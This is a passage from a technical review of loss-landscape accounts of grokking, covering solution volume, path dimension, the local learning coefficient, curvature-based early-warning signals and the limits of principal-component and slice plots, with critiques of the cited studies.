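Fan and colleagues find less volume around a generalising network than around a memorising one, whereas Zhang and colleagues find that generalising networks take up more volume in total. Both can be true if generalising regions are smaller but far more numerous. Suppose there is one memorising region with a volume of 1,000 and a million generalising regions with a volume of 1 each. A network that moves from the memorising region to a generalising one loses 99.9% of the volume around it, although generalising solutions take up a thousand times as much volume overall. Fan and colleagues give a similar explanation for why training sometimes finds small regions even though larger ones exist.

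A single long, winding valley would have the same effect, because straight lines from any point in it cover only a short stretch of it. This fits better with the low-loss paths that Tian and colleagues found between separately trained networks. Researchers would have to make both measurements on the same network to decide between the two possibilities, but so far the measurements come from different designs and different tables.

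The earlier count of memorising solutions does not account for total volume. It counts ways to fill in the table, but training searches among weight settings, and far more of these may produce the right table than any particular wrong one.

Comparing separately trained networks could show whether generalising solutions are also more varied. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 64 networks to measure how similar their weights were before and after generalisation. This requires first matching the order of the neurons in each pair of networks. Their program reordered the weights but not the constant terms, which changed what the networks compute. Opus and Lu found the mistake and drew no conclusion. The spread of the similarities grew about 5.6-fold after generalisation, but this figure depends on the same faulty reordering.

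### The shape of the path

Chan and colleagues tested the comparison with glass on the training path itself. Besides recording how far the weights moved, they measured how directly they moved. If s is the length of a stretch of the path and R is the straight-line distance between its ends, they fit

R² ∝ s^α

and define the path's dimension as 2/α. A straight path has dimension 1, and a random walk has dimension 2. Soon after training accuracy reached 99%, the dimension fell to about 1, so the weights were moving slowly and almost straight ahead.

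They interpret this as confinement in a narrow channel, but we would also expect slow, straight movement if weight decay were pulling unconfined weights along the zero-loss set. After generalisation, the dimension rose again, which they attribute to several nearby solutions. The rise could instead come from the small, fixed-size noise they added to the weights. As the optimiser's own steps shrink, this noise makes up more of the movement, and the path looks more like a random walk whatever the surface is like. They also warn that the measured dimension depends on the length of the stretch, which was 20 epochs here.

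The weight-swapping experiment gives stronger evidence that the training path matters. On average over 20 runs, networks generalised after about 650 epochs with swaps and about 3,000 with ordinary weight decay. Adding larger random noise to the weights also made networks generalise sooner. If generalising solutions were extremely rare, such crude disturbances would be unlikely to help.

### The local learning coefficient

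The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the volume around a solution shrinks as the loss threshold becomes stricter. If V(ε) is the volume in which the loss is within ε of its minimum, then for small ε, apart from a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

With two weights and the loss a² + b², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is a² and b has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. So 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters, the number of weights that affect the loss near the solution. Unlike most measures of flatness, λ stays the same when you rescale the layers without changing the output.

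The coefficient λ can fall while the volume at a fixed threshold shrinks. Suppose one region has volume 100ε and another, with a lower λ, has volume √ε. The second region is smaller at ε = 0.01 (0.1 against 1) but larger at ε = 0.000001 (0.001 against 0.0001). A result for λ therefore need not contradict the shrinking volumes that Fan and colleagues measured.

Cullen and colleagues estimated λ from the training data in 100 runs on addition mod 53. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved, while training accuracy stayed the same. The total curvature of the loss surface followed a similar pattern until the network had generalised, then rose again while λ kept falling. They suggest that fewer directions matter late in training, but the loss rises more steeply along the ones that still do.

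Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a region with high λ to one with low λ, but their formulas do not guarantee that λ falls. With K hidden units, λ is at most pK/2 for a memorising solution whose first layer stays frozen, and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalising solution. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these formulas give 27,136 and 80,896. The generalising solution can have the lower value only if it amounts to about 340 or fewer distinct neurons. Cullen and colleagues allow for such solutions and call their formula a reference value. The measured fall in λ is therefore better evidence for their description than the theory is.

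In Bayesian statistics, λ also helps determine which solution is more probable. For n training examples with average loss L, a region's free energy is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

and regions with lower free energy are more probable. This ranks the regions but does not give the time needed to move between them. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) conjectures that this time grows exponentially with the drop in free energy, by analogy with the rates of chemical reactions. In chemistry, however, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between the states themselves.

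Researchers have also tested λ on training data that fits two different rules. They used two tables for combining the same 24 symbols, each following its own algebraic rule, and trained 10,000 small networks only on the cells where the tables agree. About 93% of the networks learned neither full table, 6.5% learned the first and 0.5% the second. Networks that learned the first table tended to have lower λ, smaller weights and lower training loss than those that learned the second. Training loss and λ were so closely correlated that the experiment could not show which of them, if either, predicts which table a network learns.

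In a similar experiment with 120 symbols, λ dropped sharply just as a network learned either full table. It also fell in some networks that learned neither, perhaps because they had found another simple rule. A falling λ is therefore a sign that the network is moving to a simpler solution, but not necessarily the one the researcher had in mind.

### Curvature and early warnings

A change in the loss surface well before test loss falls could show that a network is about to generalise. Notsawo and colleagues looked for such a sign in the first 400 steps of training on addition mod 97. They removed the slow trend from the training-loss curve and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations. In one typical run, the network memorised within 300 steps and generalised at about step 7,000, so a reliable sign at step 400 would save most of the computing time.

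Across a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, the pattern of early oscillations resembled that of test accuracy after 10,000 steps. This may only mean that both depend on the same settings. Large learning rates could also increase the oscillations without leading to generalisation. For simplicity, Notsawo and colleagues counted every run that generalised as grokking, so the method predicts whether a network will generalise within the step limit, but not whether it will do so late.

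They also measured the largest and smallest curvature along the path. The largest was high and the smallest was usually close to zero, as in a long valley with steep sides. The smallest became clearly negative only during slingshot spikes. Apart from those spikes, they found no sign in the curvature that the network was crossing the top of a ridge, where the surface curves downwards in at least one direction.

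Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a measure called the commutator defect. One takes a training step on batch A and then one on batch B, and compares the result with that of the same steps in the opposite order. With g(A) and g(B) for the gradients on the two batches,

defect = ‖w(AB) − w(BA)‖ / (‖ηg(A)‖ ‖ηg(B)‖)

On a surface without curvature, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. Xu counts the warning as beginning when the defect first exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial level.

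One of the two tasks was to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and the other was to track how deeply parentheses are nested. The warning came before generalisation in all 11 command runs in which Xu could detect it, and in all 15 parenthesis runs that generalised. In earlier experiments on arithmetic, it came 600 to 1,600 steps ahead. For the command task, Xu fits the lead time to the number of steps T needed to generalise:

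lead time = 0.149 × T^1.18

This fit cannot hold for long runs. For the slowest run, which generalised at step 115,000, it predicts a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before training began.

The defect can also rise without any change in curvature, because the formula divides by the size of both gradients. Near a minimum that the two batches share, halving the distance to the minimum halves the numerator but quarters the denominator, so the defect doubles. The defect is therefore likely to rise somewhat in any network that keeps improving its fit to the training data. The most useful control is a run that fits its data equally well but never generalises. Xu trained comparison runs without weight decay. In runs that grok, Xu reports that the defect lines up with the directions of learning two to three times as strongly as with random directions.

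Xu also disturbed networks during training in ways that increased the defect. This made them generalise about 32% sooner on commands and 50% sooner on parentheses, but had no effect on arithmetic. Removing the part of the gradient at right angles to the main directions of movement delayed or prevented generalisation on all three tasks. This second result is weak evidence about the defect, because the main directions are few and removing the gradient in almost all the others would probably impair most kinds of learning.

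### Pictures of the weights

Plots of the training path usually rely on principal component analysis, which takes weights saved during a run and finds the directions in which they moved most. The plot shows the path along the first two directions, and the phases of training can appear as separate stretches of the path. For modular arithmetic, Xu found that the first direction alone accounted for 68–83% of the variance in the weights, and concluded that the path is almost one-dimensional.

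A random walk gives a similar picture. In a space with very many dimensions, the first principal component of a long random walk with equal steps accounts for 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance. The walk follows half a cosine wave along the first component and a full one along the second, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. This looks like a training run that changes course halfway, although each step is independent of the one before. Xu compared real training paths with random walks and found that the first component's share of the variance was 5 to 20 standard deviations higher in the real paths. The difference is real, but this share varies so little between such random walks that even a modest excess amounts to many standard deviations.

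Projection can also hide a turn. In the three-weight model, the path has a right-angled corner where fitting ends and the drift caused by weight decay begins. A plot of the second weight alone shows no turn, because that weight goes from −2 to 0 to 1, while the first goes from 0 to 2 to 1 and appears to double back. Principal components mainly capture large movements, which usually come early, so a small late movement may be almost invisible even if it changes every test answer. Even a visible change may come too early or too late to mark generalisation. The first principal component's share of the variance began to fall before generalisation on arithmetic and parentheses, but after it on commands.

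Other pictures show the loss on a flat slice through weight space. Fan and colleagues drew the plane through three networks trained on 100%, 10% and 1% of the handwritten digits. All three networks lie in low-loss areas when the loss is computed on the smallest training set, but only the network trained on all the digits does when the loss is computed on the full set. The slices illustrate how more data can remove solutions that had low loss on less data, but they cannot show whether the low areas are separate. A plane that cuts through a ring-shaped valley shows two isolated dips, even though the valley floor connects them.

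The number of separate regions also depends on the loss threshold. If a ridge of height 0.001 separates two points with zero loss, they belong to one region at a threshold of 0.01 and to two regions at a threshold of 0.0005. This matters for the dispute over the forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*. The commenter who counted every new piece of circuitry as a new basin divided the same surface more finely. Both sides can therefore be right about the same run, and a picture of the surface doesn't show which threshold to use.
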